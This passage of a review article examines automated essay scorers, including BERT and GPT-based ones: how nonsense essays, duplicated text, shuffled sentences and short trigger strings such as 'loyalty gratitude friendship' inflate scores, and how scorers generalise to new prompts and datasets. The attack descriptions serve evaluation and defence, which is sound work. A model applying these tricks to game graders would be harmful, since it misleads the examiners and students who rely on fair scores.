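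Perelman calls the classifier a solution in search of a problem, because no student can run the generator in an exam room. But students can memorise rare words and pad their sentences, and the classifier is unlikely to flag their essays. Cahill and colleagues largely agree that BABEL is an extreme case and that essays mixing sense with nonsense may be harder to detect. The classifier works so well because BABEL's vocabulary is unlike any student's, so it recognises the generator's style rather than nonsense in general. E-rater scores every essay that isn't flagged on the same features as before.

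Human raters are the stronger safeguard. Tests such as the GRE already compare e-rater's score with a human one, so a BABEL essay would go to another rater, and Cahill and colleagues report that ETS then typically discards the e-rater score. The practice service that Perelman used had no human rater, and Cahill and colleagues suggest automatically giving BABEL essays a 0 in such cases. Perelman's results are therefore strong evidence against using e-rater alone, but weaker evidence against using it to check a human's score.

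### Neural scorers

Scorers that learn their own features could in principle learn to detect nonsense. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tested four neural scorers and one older feature-based scorer, EASE, on ASAP. They altered 2,600 student answers by adding song lyrics, false statements or repeated sentences, deleting sentences, breaking the grammar or shuffling the order. They also had the scorers mark BABEL essays, with these average results:

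| Scorer | Set 1 (2–12) | Set 2 (1–6) | Set 7 (0–30) | Set 8 (0–60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE, feature-based | 10.0 | 4.4 | 19.1 | 43.1 |
| LSTM-MoT, reads the essay in sequence | 7.1 | 2.5 | 13.8 | 33.9 |
| SkipFlow, designed to track coherence | 6.0 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 21.9 |
| Memory network, compares essays with stored examples | 8.4 | 4.0 | 18.4 | 40.1 |
| BERT-based | 10.8 | 5.6 | 26.2 | 53.0 |

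The BERT-based scorer did worst. Its developers had designed it to catch shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays, but this evidently did not protect it against a new trick.

The scorers also differed widely on the altered student answers. EASE raised about 80% of the scores, including 83% of those for answers with broken grammar. LSTM-MoT lowered about 90%, typically by around a quarter of the scale. Kabra and colleagues conclude that no published scorer is robust, but LSTM-MoT did much better on these alterations than that conclusion suggests. When the researchers deleted sentences, the memory network raised 54% of the scores by about 30% of the scale and lowered the rest by about 22%, so these changes would partly cancel out in an average.

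Kabra and colleagues surveyed 200 participants to find out how people would score altered essays. About 92% lowered the score when the researchers added song lyrics. When the sentences were shuffled, only 69% lowered it and 15% raised it. Participants also took off slightly more for irrelevant true statements (29%) than for false ones (24%). A lower score is therefore not always the only reasonable response. In the ASAP sets that test reading comprehension, a shuffled list of correct points may still show good understanding, so ignoring order is a much less serious fault in scoring those answers than in scoring persuasive essays.

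Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, examined SkipFlow, the memory network and a BERT-based scorer of their own. They divided each essay's score among its words, then deleted the words with the smallest shares. With a quarter of the words removed, the BERT-based scorer kept at least 95% of its original QWK. Shuffling the sentences changed SkipFlow's scores by 10% and the other two scorers' by 2–3%, and about half of the changes were increases. The scores depended mainly on which words an essay contained and little on their order.

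Singla and colleagues searched for short strings of words that would raise scores on any essay. On one prompt, adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised all of SkipFlow's scores, by half the scale on average. SkipFlow had given BABEL essays the lowest scores of the five scorers in the table, so doing well on that test did not protect it from this attack. Across the results that Singla and colleagues tabulate, three-word strings raised between 41% and 100% of scores, depending on the scorer and prompt. Finding the strings required access to the scorer's internal calculations, which a student wouldn't have, but a leaked string could help every candidate.

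Two experienced language-testing raters confirmed that the automated scorers were wrong. They saw 50 examples of each kind of alteration and agreed that scores should fall for shuffled essays and those with deleted words, and fall slightly for those with added strings. Singla and colleagues proposed detectors as a remedy. One measures how poorly a language model predicts an essay's wording, since nonsense and shuffled text are hard to predict. On one prompt it caught every shuffled and BABEL essay and 82.5% of those with substituted synonyms, while wrongly flagging about 1% of normal essays. In a programme with 100,000 candidates, that would mean a manageable 1,000 or so unnecessary human ratings.

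Changing the scoring system can reintroduce an old weakness. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, fine-tuned DeBERTa to score essays and found it highly susceptible to duplicated text, the trick that had worked on e-rater in 2001. Duplicating the text raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6.

One likely reason is that students almost never submit shuffled or duplicated essays, so a scorer trained on real essays can agree closely with raters without learning how to score altered ones. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT-type models agreed with raters better than general-purpose language models did, but responded mainly to errors and language complexity and had difficulty detecting disrupted organisation. GPT-4 and similar models responded to all three qualities.

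### Scorers built on large language models

Walsh and Ivan (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*. They tested an automated scorer for a situational judgement test that measures skills such as collaboration and critical thinking. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends clashing over how to run a group project, and write how they would respond. GPT-5-series models search the answer for evidence of these skills, and a regression trained on human ratings converts that evidence into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that administers the test.

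They altered 545 answers, averaging 54 words, and scored them again. The last column gives the change in standard deviations.

| Version of the answer | Mean score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
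| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewritten at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at about a thirteenth-grade level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Padding an answer by restating the scenario made it 77% longer and had virtually no effect on its score. Misspelling had little effect until the text became barely legible. A valid score should behave this way, because the test is not meant to measure writing.

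Other results are less reassuring. The average score rose by 0.33 points, or almost 0.3 of a standard deviation, from the simplest wording to the most complex. That is small but not negligible for a test that excludes writing style. Part of the rise may be legitimate, because the simplest versions were also shorter and may have lost some content. The stock phrase raised the average by only 0.17 but narrowed the spread of scores, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. Off-topic answers lost a lot, but only 35% of the answers moved to a question on a different skill received the minimum score.

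It is also debatable whether repeating an answer should lower its score. Walsh and Ivan defend the penalty, arguing that repetition makes a response less clear. But the repeated answer still shows the same skills, so under a strict reading of the construct its score should not change. Walsh and Ivan did not ask human raters to score the altered answers, which could have helped to settle the question.

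Walsh and Ivan suggest that scorers based on large language models may overcome earlier scorers' dependence on length. Their comparison with Ravindran and Choi's result is encouraging but can't isolate the cause of the difference, because the two scorers also differ in training, the construct they measure and the length of the texts they score.

A language model does not necessarily ignore style just because its instructions tell it to. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, told two open-weight models to judge only content, and not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language. The researchers wrote answers to 20 essay questions, then made three altered versions of each. The models' average deductions, on a scale of 1 to 10, were:

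| Alteration | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The same kinds of alteration had little effect on answers to mathematics and programming questions, most likely because style affects a model's judgment more when there is no clearly correct answer. However, the sample is small, and an informal rewrite of an argument can easily lose a qualification or a logical link. Jadhav and colleagues intended to preserve the content but did not have independent raters check that they had done so. Some of the deductions for informal language may therefore be deserved.

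*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a study of short answers, found that automatic synonym substitution reduced the model's accuracy more than typing errors or added words did. But some substitutions changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the model may have been right to reject some answers that the researchers still counted as correct.

### Essays written by AI

Essays written by language models provide another kind of test, because they can combine nearly faultless English with weak ideas. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models from 2023 and 2024 write 200 essays each on two GRE prompts. Both e-rater and professional GRE raters, who didn't know that any of the essays came from AI, scored them from 0 to 6.

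E-rater's average score was higher than the raters' for all ten models. For nine of them the gap was between 0.3 and 0.8 of a point. GPT-4o's essays, for example, averaged 4.67 from the raters and 5.32 from e-rater. The exception was the original Llama model, whose essays averaged 1.82 from the raters and 4.04 from e-rater. Zhong and colleagues, several of whom work at ETS, explain that e-rater's language features are adequate for human essays but not for AI essays with almost impeccable language and shallow meaning. E-rater's developers calibrated it on human essays, where good grammar is a much better sign of good ideas than in AI essays.

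Scorers that are language models may have an additional bias. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such scorers tend to rate GPT-written text more favourably than human writing, and an earlier one that GPT-4 gives higher scores to more predictable text. Because the AI-written text may be better, researchers need blind human ratings of the same essays to establish bias, as in Zhong and colleagues' study.

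Even a perfectly fair score for an AI-written essay would not be a valid measure of the student who submitted it. Better scoring cannot solve this, because the problem is who wrote the essay.

### The limits of alteration tests

A scorer can pass many of these tests without measuring writing ability. One that gave every essay a 3 would pass every test in which the score should stay the same, though it would fail those in which the score should drop. A scorer that combined a spelling check with detectors for repeated, shuffled and off-topic text could pass both kinds of test and still be unable to tell a sound argument from a poor one.

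Most of the alterations are also much cruder than the differences between real essays. Few students put their sentences in random order, but many give a reason that doesn't support their conclusion. A scorer may be able to detect shuffling just from a phrase like "for this reason" after an unrelated sentence, but it has to follow the argument to detect a weak reason. Failing a crude test is therefore more informative than passing one. If a scorer gives an essay the same score after its sentences are shuffled, it is unlikely to detect a subtle flaw in the essay's logic.

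The same result can also count for or against a scorer, depending on the construct. Walsh and Ivan's test excludes spelling, so misspellings were right to have little effect on their scorer's results. But in a test of written English whose rubric rewards accuracy, a scorer whose scores barely changed when 30% of the characters were wrong would fail to measure part of the construct.

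## Trained scorers tested on new prompts and new datasets

Examination boards regularly replace their prompts, and teachers constantly set new ones. A scorer trained on essays about one topic may have learned to rely on words that matter only for that topic. Bexte, Ding and Horbach (2025), in *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training*, give the example of a prompt about a supposed face on Mars, which could teach a scorer to rely on "Mars" and "aliens", words that don't help in scoring essays about mobile phones. Retraining the scorer for every prompt avoids the problem, but people must first score hundreds of essays by hand, which is the work that automated scoring was meant to save.

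### Leave-one-prompt-out tests

In the usual cross-prompt test, researchers train the scorer on essays for all prompts but one, then test it on the essays for the remaining prompt. They repeat this for each prompt and average the results. ASAP has eight prompts, so the test takes eight rounds. Ridley and colleagues used this procedure in *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer* (2020), following Jin and colleagues' 2018 work, and most later researchers have done the same.

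Ordinary cross-validation is a much easier test, because it splits the essays at random, so the training essays cover every prompt in the test set. For example, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) points out that Liu, Lu and Qi reported a QWK of 0.81 in 2025 for GPT models fine-tuned on TOEFL11, but their test essays answered the same eight prompts as their training essays. The result therefore doesn't show how well the models would score essays on a new prompt.

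In 2015, Phandi and colleagues reported poor results when they trained a scorer only on other prompts, so their method added a small number of scored essays from the new prompt. Jin and colleagues needed no such essays. They first trained a simple ranking model on other prompts, using features such as grammatical errors that should matter on any topic. They then trained a neural network on the new essays that this model rated very good or very bad, treating its scores as if they were human ones. The network could learn the new topic's vocabulary from these essays, but it would also learn any mistake the ranking model had made. If the ranking model mostly chose long essays as the best, the network would learn to score long essays higher too.

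Bexte and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy directly by training a separate scorer on each prompt in PERSUADE and ASAP. They tested each scorer on unseen essays for its own prompt and on essays for the other prompts. The table shows average QWK values. Source-based prompts ask students to write about a text they have read, and independent prompts do not.

| Trained on one prompt | Same prompt | Other source-based prompts | Other independent prompts |
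|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE, source-based | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| PERSUADE, independent | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| ASAP, source-based | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| ASAP, independent | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Overall, QWK fell from 0.75 to 0.60 on PERSUADE and from 0.77 to 0.44 on ASAP. The fall was smallest between independent PERSUADE prompts, which all ask students to argue for an opinion and share a rubric. The training prompt also made a large difference. A scorer trained on PERSUADE essays about distance learning reached 0.69 on the other prompts, while one trained on essays about a text called "A Cowboy Who Rode the Waves" reached 0.41.

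Scorers trained on many prompts still do worse on a new one. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, compared nine methods on 20,626 PERSUADE essays from 12 prompts. Five were trained on essays from the prompt being tested, and four on essays from the other prompts. The first group did 18% to 26% better, depending on the measure. Some of that difference may come from the methods, since the two groups had none in common. However, Bexte and colleagues used one method throughout, and the drop they found on PERSUADE was also about 20%.

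### Why simple features rival complex models

If topic words are the problem, one remedy is to leave them out. In *Task-Independent Features for Automated Essay Grading* (2015), Zesch, Wojatzki and Scholten-Akoun trained scorers on English and German essays using only features that should mean much the same on any task. These scorers transferred better, especially between tasks of the same type. Yang and colleagues found that a support vector machine, a standard statistical method, often beat neural networks on new prompts when it used features of this kind. Those networks dated from 2018 and 2020, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

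In *Conundrums in Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring*, Li and Ng (2024) asked whether recent cross-prompt scorers needed their complicated parts. They gave a small neural network only numerical features of each essay. Some features, such as readability indices and clause counts, came from earlier scorers. The new ones included 902 counts of pairs of word types (a conjunction followed by a noun, for example), 218 features based on pronouns, and four that compared the essay's meaning with that of the prompt. Li and Ng then tried discarding every feature that correlated only weakly with human scores on the training prompts.

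With all the features and no filtering, average QWK on held-out ASAP prompts was 0.623. Filtering raised it to 0.698. The best published result at the time was 0.687, from PMAES, a neural scorer that adapts to a new prompt using unscored essays written for it. A lead of 0.011 from a single training run is too small to show that the features are better, but the result does show that the more complex model was not needed to reach that level.

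Even the 0.687 is uncertain. When Li and Ng ran PMAES for their paper on ICLE++, it reached only 0.599 on held-out ASAP prompts. The two evaluations may have differed in details such as which essays they used for tuning, but a difference of 0.09 for the same method on the same dataset is larger than most reported improvements. Suleiman and Goweder (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Factors Influence Cross-Prompt Scoring of Arabic Essays*. In early runs, a more complex model seemed to beat a simpler one by 0.637 to 0.556, but the advantage disappeared once they split the text and chose the final version of each model in the same way. In the corrected comparison, BERT only matched a feature-based scorer, at 0.621.

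Larger models have not clearly improved accuracy on new prompts. Lee, Liang and Wu (2025), in *Composable Cross-prompt Essay Scoring by Merging Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on seven ASAP prompts at a time and tested it on the eighth. Its average QWK was 0.601, almost 0.10 below that of Li and Ng's small network. Much of the gap comes from one narrative prompt with a scale from 0 to 60, on which Llama reached 0.257 and the small network 0.654. Llama had to write out a number on a scale it had not been trained on, while the small network predicted a value between 0 and 1 that the researchers then converted to the prompt's scale. Without that prompt, the averages are 0.65 for Llama and 0.70 for the small network.

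Across all of ASAP, the features most closely related to human scores were the numbers of words, different words, complex words, syllables and sentences. Li and Ng observe that all of these rise with essay length. A scorer can therefore transfer well between ASAP prompts mainly because longer essays get higher scores on nearly all of them, which makes the success of simple features less encouraging.

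### Scoring an essay by comparison with its neighbours

Many cross-prompt scorers also use some information from the new prompt. Li and Ng rescaled most of the features they took from earlier work within each prompt, so that each feature measures how an essay compares with others on the same topic. This makes sense because 200 words may be long for a response to a text but short for a persuasive essay. However, the scorer then needs a batch of essays on the same prompt before it can score any of them.

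It also means the score depends on the other essays in the batch. Suppose essays in one class average 250 words with a standard deviation of 50. An essay of 300 words is then one standard deviation above the mean. In a stronger class, where the average is 350 words and the standard deviation is the same, that essay is one standard deviation below the mean, so the scorer receives a value of −1 instead of 1. If every student in a school wrote better essays this year than last, scores based only on features measured relative to the batch would fail to reflect most of the improvement.

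Lee and colleagues build a similar assumption into a more elaborate method. They fine-tune a separate copy of a language model on each training prompt and then combine the copies without retraining. If θ₀ stands for the original model's parameters and θⱼ for the parameters after training on prompt *j*, the combined model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_j \lambda_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_0)$$

Each λ sets how much the scorer draws on one training prompt. The new prompt has no human scores, so the researchers choose the λ values by trying them on its unscored essays. They look for values that make the model confident about each essay and keep the overall distribution of scores close to that of the training prompts. However, the model can be confident and wrong. Matching the earlier distribution is reasonable if the new writers are about as good as the old ones, but otherwise it pulls their scores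 towards the wrong average.

This method would let a testing company share its trained models without releasing students' essays. Lee and colleagues also state that it consistently does better than training one model on all the prompts together, but with Llama on ASAP the two averages were nearly the same, at 0.602 and 0.601.

Li and Ng (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits*, examine the same kind of help, which they call transductive learning. The model may study the unscored test essays before it scores them. They intend this for classrooms, where a teacher who has set a new prompt soon has a full set of essays but no scores. When the aim is to rank students within one class, it hardly matters that their scores depend on each other. That dependence would be hard to defend in an examination that reports a fixed standard from year to year.

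### More training prompts or better-chosen ones

A scorer trained on several prompts should be less able to rely on the vocabulary of any one of them. Bexte and colleagues tested this with a scorer that uses a neural network to predict the difference in score between a new essay and a reference essay whose score is known. If the reference essay has a 2 and the predicted difference is +1, the new essay gets a 3. The scorer repeats this with 25 reference essays and averages the results.

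The researchers compared two ways of choosing the training pairs. In the standard way, both essays in a pair answer the same prompt. In the alternative, they always answer different prompts, so shared topic words don't help identify the better essay. The alternative did better on new prompts, and its advantage grew as the training data covered more prompts. In the most extreme case, QWK was 0.26 with same-prompt pairs and 0.55 with different-prompt pairs.

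The doubling comes from the way of pairing, not from adding prompts. Bexte and colleagues kept the total number of training pairs the same, so each added prompt left fewer pairs for the others. As prompts were added, the scorers trained on standard pairs tended to get worse, while those trained on mixed pairs held steady or improved. The doubling is therefore measured against a method whose results were getting worse. The better figure of 0.55 is still about 0.20 below what a scorer achieved on a prompt it had trained on. The researchers cut training short to save computing time, and they expect longer training to give higher values.

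Adding training prompts can even make a scorer perform worse. In a pilot study, Lee and colleagues trained BERT on different combinations of ASAP prompts and tested it on one of the narrative prompts. Some smaller combinations gave clearly better results than all seven training prompts together, and results were similar for other test prompts. This fits the finding that scorers transfer best between similar tasks. A testing programme with a large archive would probably do better by training only on past prompts that resemble the new one, but it is hard to know in advance which prompts those are.

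### The objection to ASAP

Li and Ng raise a more basic objection in their paper on ICLE++. ASAP mixes three kinds of writing, each with its own rubric. When researchers hold out one of ASAP's two narrative prompts, six of the seven training prompts are for other kinds of writing. Li and Ng call this setup strange because the qualities that make a story good differ from those that make an argument good.

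A scorer may do badly on the held-out stories because it learned from its training essays what makes an argument good, even if it has no difficulty with new topics. If it does well, it must be using something that stories, arguments and summaries have in common, such as length or correct spelling. A high average on ASAP is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can judge the qualities particular to any one genre.

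Results on new prompts are harder to interpret when the score scale also changes. *MAPLE* (Albatarni, Bashendy and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that learns from many small practice transfers between prompts. The method beat strong competitors by 0.085 QWK on ELLIPSE and by 0.03 on the Arabic dataset LAILA. On ASAP, where the score range varies between prompts, it improved the scoring of only some traits. PERSUADE's independent prompts, ELLIPSE and ICLE++ are better for testing how a scorer handles a new topic, because each keeps the same rubric across prompts.

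### From ASAP to other datasets

When a scorer is tested on new prompts from the same dataset, similar students still write the essays, and raters trained in the same way still score them. Testing on a different dataset changes the writers, prompts and raters together, and usually the rubric. This is closer to what happens when a school buys a scorer developed elsewhere.

Eltanbouly, Sayed and Elsayed (2026) carried out the broadest comparison of this kind in *Is One Dataset Enough for Evaluation?*. They tested eight cross-prompt scorers on three datasets, both within the dataset used for training and on a dataset the scorer had not seen. Performance was markedly inconsistent, and they concluded that results on one dataset are not enough to build a scorer that will work on others. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 QWK on ASAP is therefore a poor reason to choose one scorer over another for a different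 test.

Lee and colleagues also ran a cross-dataset test, training on all eight ASAP prompts and testing on eight from PERSUADE. Both datasets contain essays by American school students, so the shift between them is fairly mild. But they report that leading cross-prompt methods, including PMAES, performed poorly, while their merged models did better.

When a scorer fails such a test, it is hard to tell which change caused the failure. *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of scoring essays for critical thinking, isolates the effect of changing the rubric. It trains scorers on some rubrics and tests them on others, in some conditions with new essays and in others with the same essays. When the essays stay the same, topic and writer can't explain a scorer's errors, so the scorer has failed to apply the new criteria.

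ICLE++ makes a useful contrast with ASAP because its essays are so similar in length that length hardly separates the good ones from the bad. Li and Ng ran several leading scorers on both datasets, with these QWK values:

| Scorer and test | ASAP | ICLE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Uto and colleagues' scorer, prompts seen in training | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Kumar and colleagues' scorer, prompts seen in training | 0.68 | 0.31 |
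| PMAES, new prompts | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Formula using human trait scores, new prompts | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Li and Ng retrained the scorers on each dataset, and the table shows that methods developed on ASAP learn much less from ICLE++ than from ASAP. Because of the retraining, it does not show how a scorer trained only on ASAP would perform on ICLE++.

The lack of a length signal is a likely cause. On ASAP, the number of different words in an essay correlates with its score at 0.69. On ICLE++, the most strongly correlated of the same 86 features is a readability index, at 0.31. But PMAES also had far fewer training essays from ICLE++ in each round of the cross-prompt test, about 600 compared with nearly 10,000 from ASAP. Almost 90% of the ICLE++ essays also have a score of 2.5, 3 or 3.5, and this narrow range makes a high QWK harder to reach.

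Neither the narrow range nor careless human scoring can explain the whole fall. Two annotators scoring the same ICLE++ essays independently agreed at 0.81, so people could tell the essays apart. Li and Ng also fitted a simple formula that predicts an essay's overall score from the human scores for its ten traits (last row of the table). On new prompts, its predictions matched the human overall scores nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or better. The relationship between traits such as persuasiveness and organisation and overall quality therefore carries over from topic to topic, although the annotators scored the traits before the essay as a whole, which probably strengthens the connection. The automated scorers have difficulty measuring the traits from the text. On new ICLE++ prompts, PMAES agreed with the human scores at 0.36 for sentence structure and at 0.08 for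 persuasiveness.

### Between two English examinations

A testing programme that moves to a new examination can usually have some essays scored by hand. In *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring*, Nguyen (2026) tested how useful a small number of these would be. The two datasets were FCE and a public collection of 710 essays from IELTS, another test of English as a foreign language. FCE candidates write letters, articles and stories, and they often use words such as "I", "dear" and "shopping". The IELTS essays are arguments on general topics, with longer and more complex sentences.

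Nguyen trained three encoders on essays from one examination, then on 50, 100 or 200 scored essays from a second, and tested them on unseen essays from the second. The "Full training" column gives the QWK of the same encoder trained on 70% of the second examination's essays and none from the first.

| Transfer | Encoder | 50 essays | 100 essays | 200 essays | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
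| IELTS to FCE | BERT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| IELTS to FCE | RoBERTa | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| IELTS to FCE | DistilBERT | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| FCE to IELTS | BERT | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| FCE to IELTS | RoBERTa | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| FCE to IELTS | DistilBERT | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With 200 essays, five of the six transferred scorers matched or beat full training on the new examination. This is encouraging for anyone starting a new test, but the comparison favours transfer from FCE to IELTS more than the reverse. Full training on IELTS used only about 500 essays, while the scorers transferred from FCE had already trained on well over 1,000 answers before they saw any IELTS essays.

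The experiment can't show how much training on the first examination contributed, because Nguyen did not test scorers trained only on the 50, 100 or 200 new essays. Those essays alone may account for some of the performance. Nguyen also did not test scorers trained without any new essays, which would have shown how well training on the first examination transfers by itself. Each figure comes from one training run. The IELTS test set has only about 107 essays, so chance alone could raise or lower a QWK of 0.70 by about 0.10. The steady rise from 50 to 200 essays is more trustworthy than any single value because it appears for all three encoders in both directions of transfer.

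The study mainly tested whether scorers improve when an encoder is first trained on a large collection of learners' writing. This extra training did not reliably improve transfer. When moved from FCE to IELTS with 50 essays, BERT with the extra training had a QWK of only 0.38, compared with 0.72 for ordinary BERT. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.70, not far below ordinary BERT's 0.75, so it put the essays in roughly the right order but had not learned to use the IELTS scale. With 100 essays, its QWK rose to 0.63, while the rank correlation hardly changed.

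Nguyen left the prompt out of the scorers' input to keep the comparison between encoders simple. The scorers therefore couldn't directly assess whether a candidate had answered the question, and a good result on another examination can't show that they assessed this.

### Features and rubrics from other tests

Chikake and Mihailov (2026), in *A Hybrid Approach to Zero-Shot Cross-Corpus Essay Scoring*, make the strongest claims for transfer across datasets. They had developed 95 text features for placing learners' writing on the six levels from A1 to C2. Of these, 21 describe vocabulary, 64 word forms and parts of speech, and ten sentence structure. They then used the same features on 17,307 essays from ASAP 2.0, which they treat as writing by native speakers.

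A random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, predicted the human scores from these features with a QWK of 0.719. Its predictions matched the human score exactly for 59% of the essays and were within one point for 97%. Chikake and Mihailov conclude that such features are the most portable way of assessing writing, more portable than rubrics given to a language model.

But they trained the random forest on ASAP 2.0 itself. They divided its essays into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so the human scores on ASAP 2.0 determined how much each feature counted, and only the features carried over from the learners' dataset. Because they ignored prompts when dividing the essays, the test essays also answered prompts that were in the training data. The 0.719 is respectable for a scorer without a neural network, and it shows that features designed for learners' writing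 are also informative about these students' essays. To test whether a scorer transfers, the researchers would have had to train the forest on the learners' writing and apply it to ASAP 2.0 unchanged.

The comparison with rubrics is uneven for the same reason. The language model had no ASAP 2.0 scores to learn from, while the forest had nearly 14,000 in each round.

Chikake and Mihailov also tested how much the forest depended on length. The number of content words accounted for 52% of total feature importance, by far the largest share. When they removed four length features, however, QWK fell only from 0.719 to 0.708. This may mean, as they conclude, that the forest captures much more than length, but many of the other 91 features also change with length. For example, the proportion of different words tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so the forest could recover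 much of an essay's length from features like that one. Comparing essays of similar length is a better test. When they divided the essays into four groups by length, QWK within the groups was between 0.20 and 0.47, so the forest was detecting some other differences in quality. QWK would be lower within a group in any case, because the scores there vary less.

Chikake and Mihailov sorted the essays into six clusters by their features alone and report a QWK of 0.623 for a method that uses no human scores. Clusters have no natural order, so the researchers had to decide which score to give each one, and the paper does not explain how they did this. If they used human scores to decide, the method partly relied on them.

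They also report a QWK of 0.828 on a subset of 5,006 essays with nearly equal numbers at every score except 6, and write that balancing "transforms performance". The rise in QWK is mostly a result of how it is calculated. QWK compares the size of the errors with the spread of the scores, and the scores in the balanced subset are more spread out. In the full dataset, 86% of the essays have a score of 2, 3 or 4, and the standard deviation is about 1.04 points. In the subset it is about 1.49, so the variance roughly doubles. If the forest's errors had stayed the same average size and its own scores had spread out in proportion, QWK would have risen to about 0.86. The actual figure of 0.828 means that the errors became slightly larger. Exact agreement also fell, from 59% to 52%.

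The last part of the study transferred rubrics instead of features. The researchers gave a language model the criteria from different tests and had it score 198 ASAP 2.0 essays, 33 at each human score. With a rubric written for ASAP, the model's QWK was 0.47 and its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.70. With the IELTS coherence criterion, the rank correlation was almost as high, at 0.64, but QWK was only 0.25.

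The reason is that the model gave every essay a 4 or a 5 when it used the IELTS criterion. Suppose it had sorted the essays perfectly, giving a 4 to all those with human scores of 1 to 3 and a 5 to all the rest. The human scores have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.92, the machine scores have a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the covariance between them is 0.75. The formula given earlier then yields

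$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2 \times 0.75}{2.92 + 0.25 + (3.5 - 4.5)^2} = 0.36$$

No other way of dividing these essays between 4 and 5 would give a higher QWK. The low QWK is therefore mainly a problem of scale, and a developer with a few human-scored essays could correct much of it by spreading the scores out. This would help little if the scorer had ranked the essays in the wrong order.

Chikake and Mihailov attribute the ASAP rubric's better results to its match with the writers, since IELTS is for people learning English. That is plausible, but the ASAP rubric also covers the whole essay and uses the human raters' scale of 1 to 6, while the IELTS criterion covers only coherence and uses a scale of 0 to 9. Rewriting the full IELTS rubric for a scale of 1 to 6 could separate these explanations. If the model still gave nearly every essay a 4 or a 5, the difference in scale could not be the reason.

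## Language models that score without training on scored essays

A language model that scores from a rubric alone has no set of scored essays to overfit, unlike a model trained on such essays. If it really applies the rubric, it should work on any prompt and for any group of writers, and a school could change what the model measures by changing the rubric.

### Five models on three datasets

Kucia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS in two (20 and 120 billion). They used ASAP 2.0, ELLIPSE and DREsS, which has 8,487 essays by learners of English with expert scores for content, organisation and language. The 70-billion-parameter Llama agreed best with the human scores on all three datasets, ahead of the 405-billion-parameter version. The table gives the 70-billion-parameter model's results, with the average error (machine score minus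 human score) in points.

| Dataset and trait | QWK, short instructions | QWK, full rubric | Average error, short | Average error, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, holistic | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| ELLIPSE, average of six traits | 0.32 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.57 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.20 | 0.16 | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| ELLIPSE, conventions | 0.22 | 0.20 | −1.05 | −1.03 |
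| DREsS, average of three traits | 0.41 | 0.39 | −0.19 | −0.34 |

The best figure for each dataset (0.60, 0.32 and 0.41) is below the 0.70 threshold, while scorers trained on ASAP 2.0 reach 0.78 to 0.80.

On ELLIPSE, Llama scored grammar and conventions about one point too low on a five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model focuses on formal correctness, while human raters forgive errors that leave the message clear. They also note that they did not tell the model the writers were learners, so it may have applied a native speaker's standard. The second explanation would be easy to test by adding that information to the instructions.

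Much of the poor agreement on grammar comes from this harshness. The QWK formula given earlier implies that Llama's grammar scores correlate with the human scores at about 0.50, and that adding a point to each of Llama's scores would raise QWK from 0.20 to about 0.49. The same correction would hardly help with content in DREsS, where the average error was only 0.18. QWK for content was still 0.39 because the model ordered the essays differently from the raters.

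The full rubric improved agreement on holistic scores but usually reduced it on traits. Kucia and colleagues think that a holistic description helps the model produce one coherent judgment, while descriptions of several traits at once impose competing demands and make it stricter. Their figures support the claim about strictness. With the full rubric, the average error on cohesion went from −0.12 to −0.55, but the correlation implied by the figures stayed at about 0.59. On ASAP 2.0 the rubric nearly eliminated the average error, and the implied correlation again stayed at about 0.6. In both cases the rubric mainly changed how the model used the scale and had little effect on which essays it scored higher.

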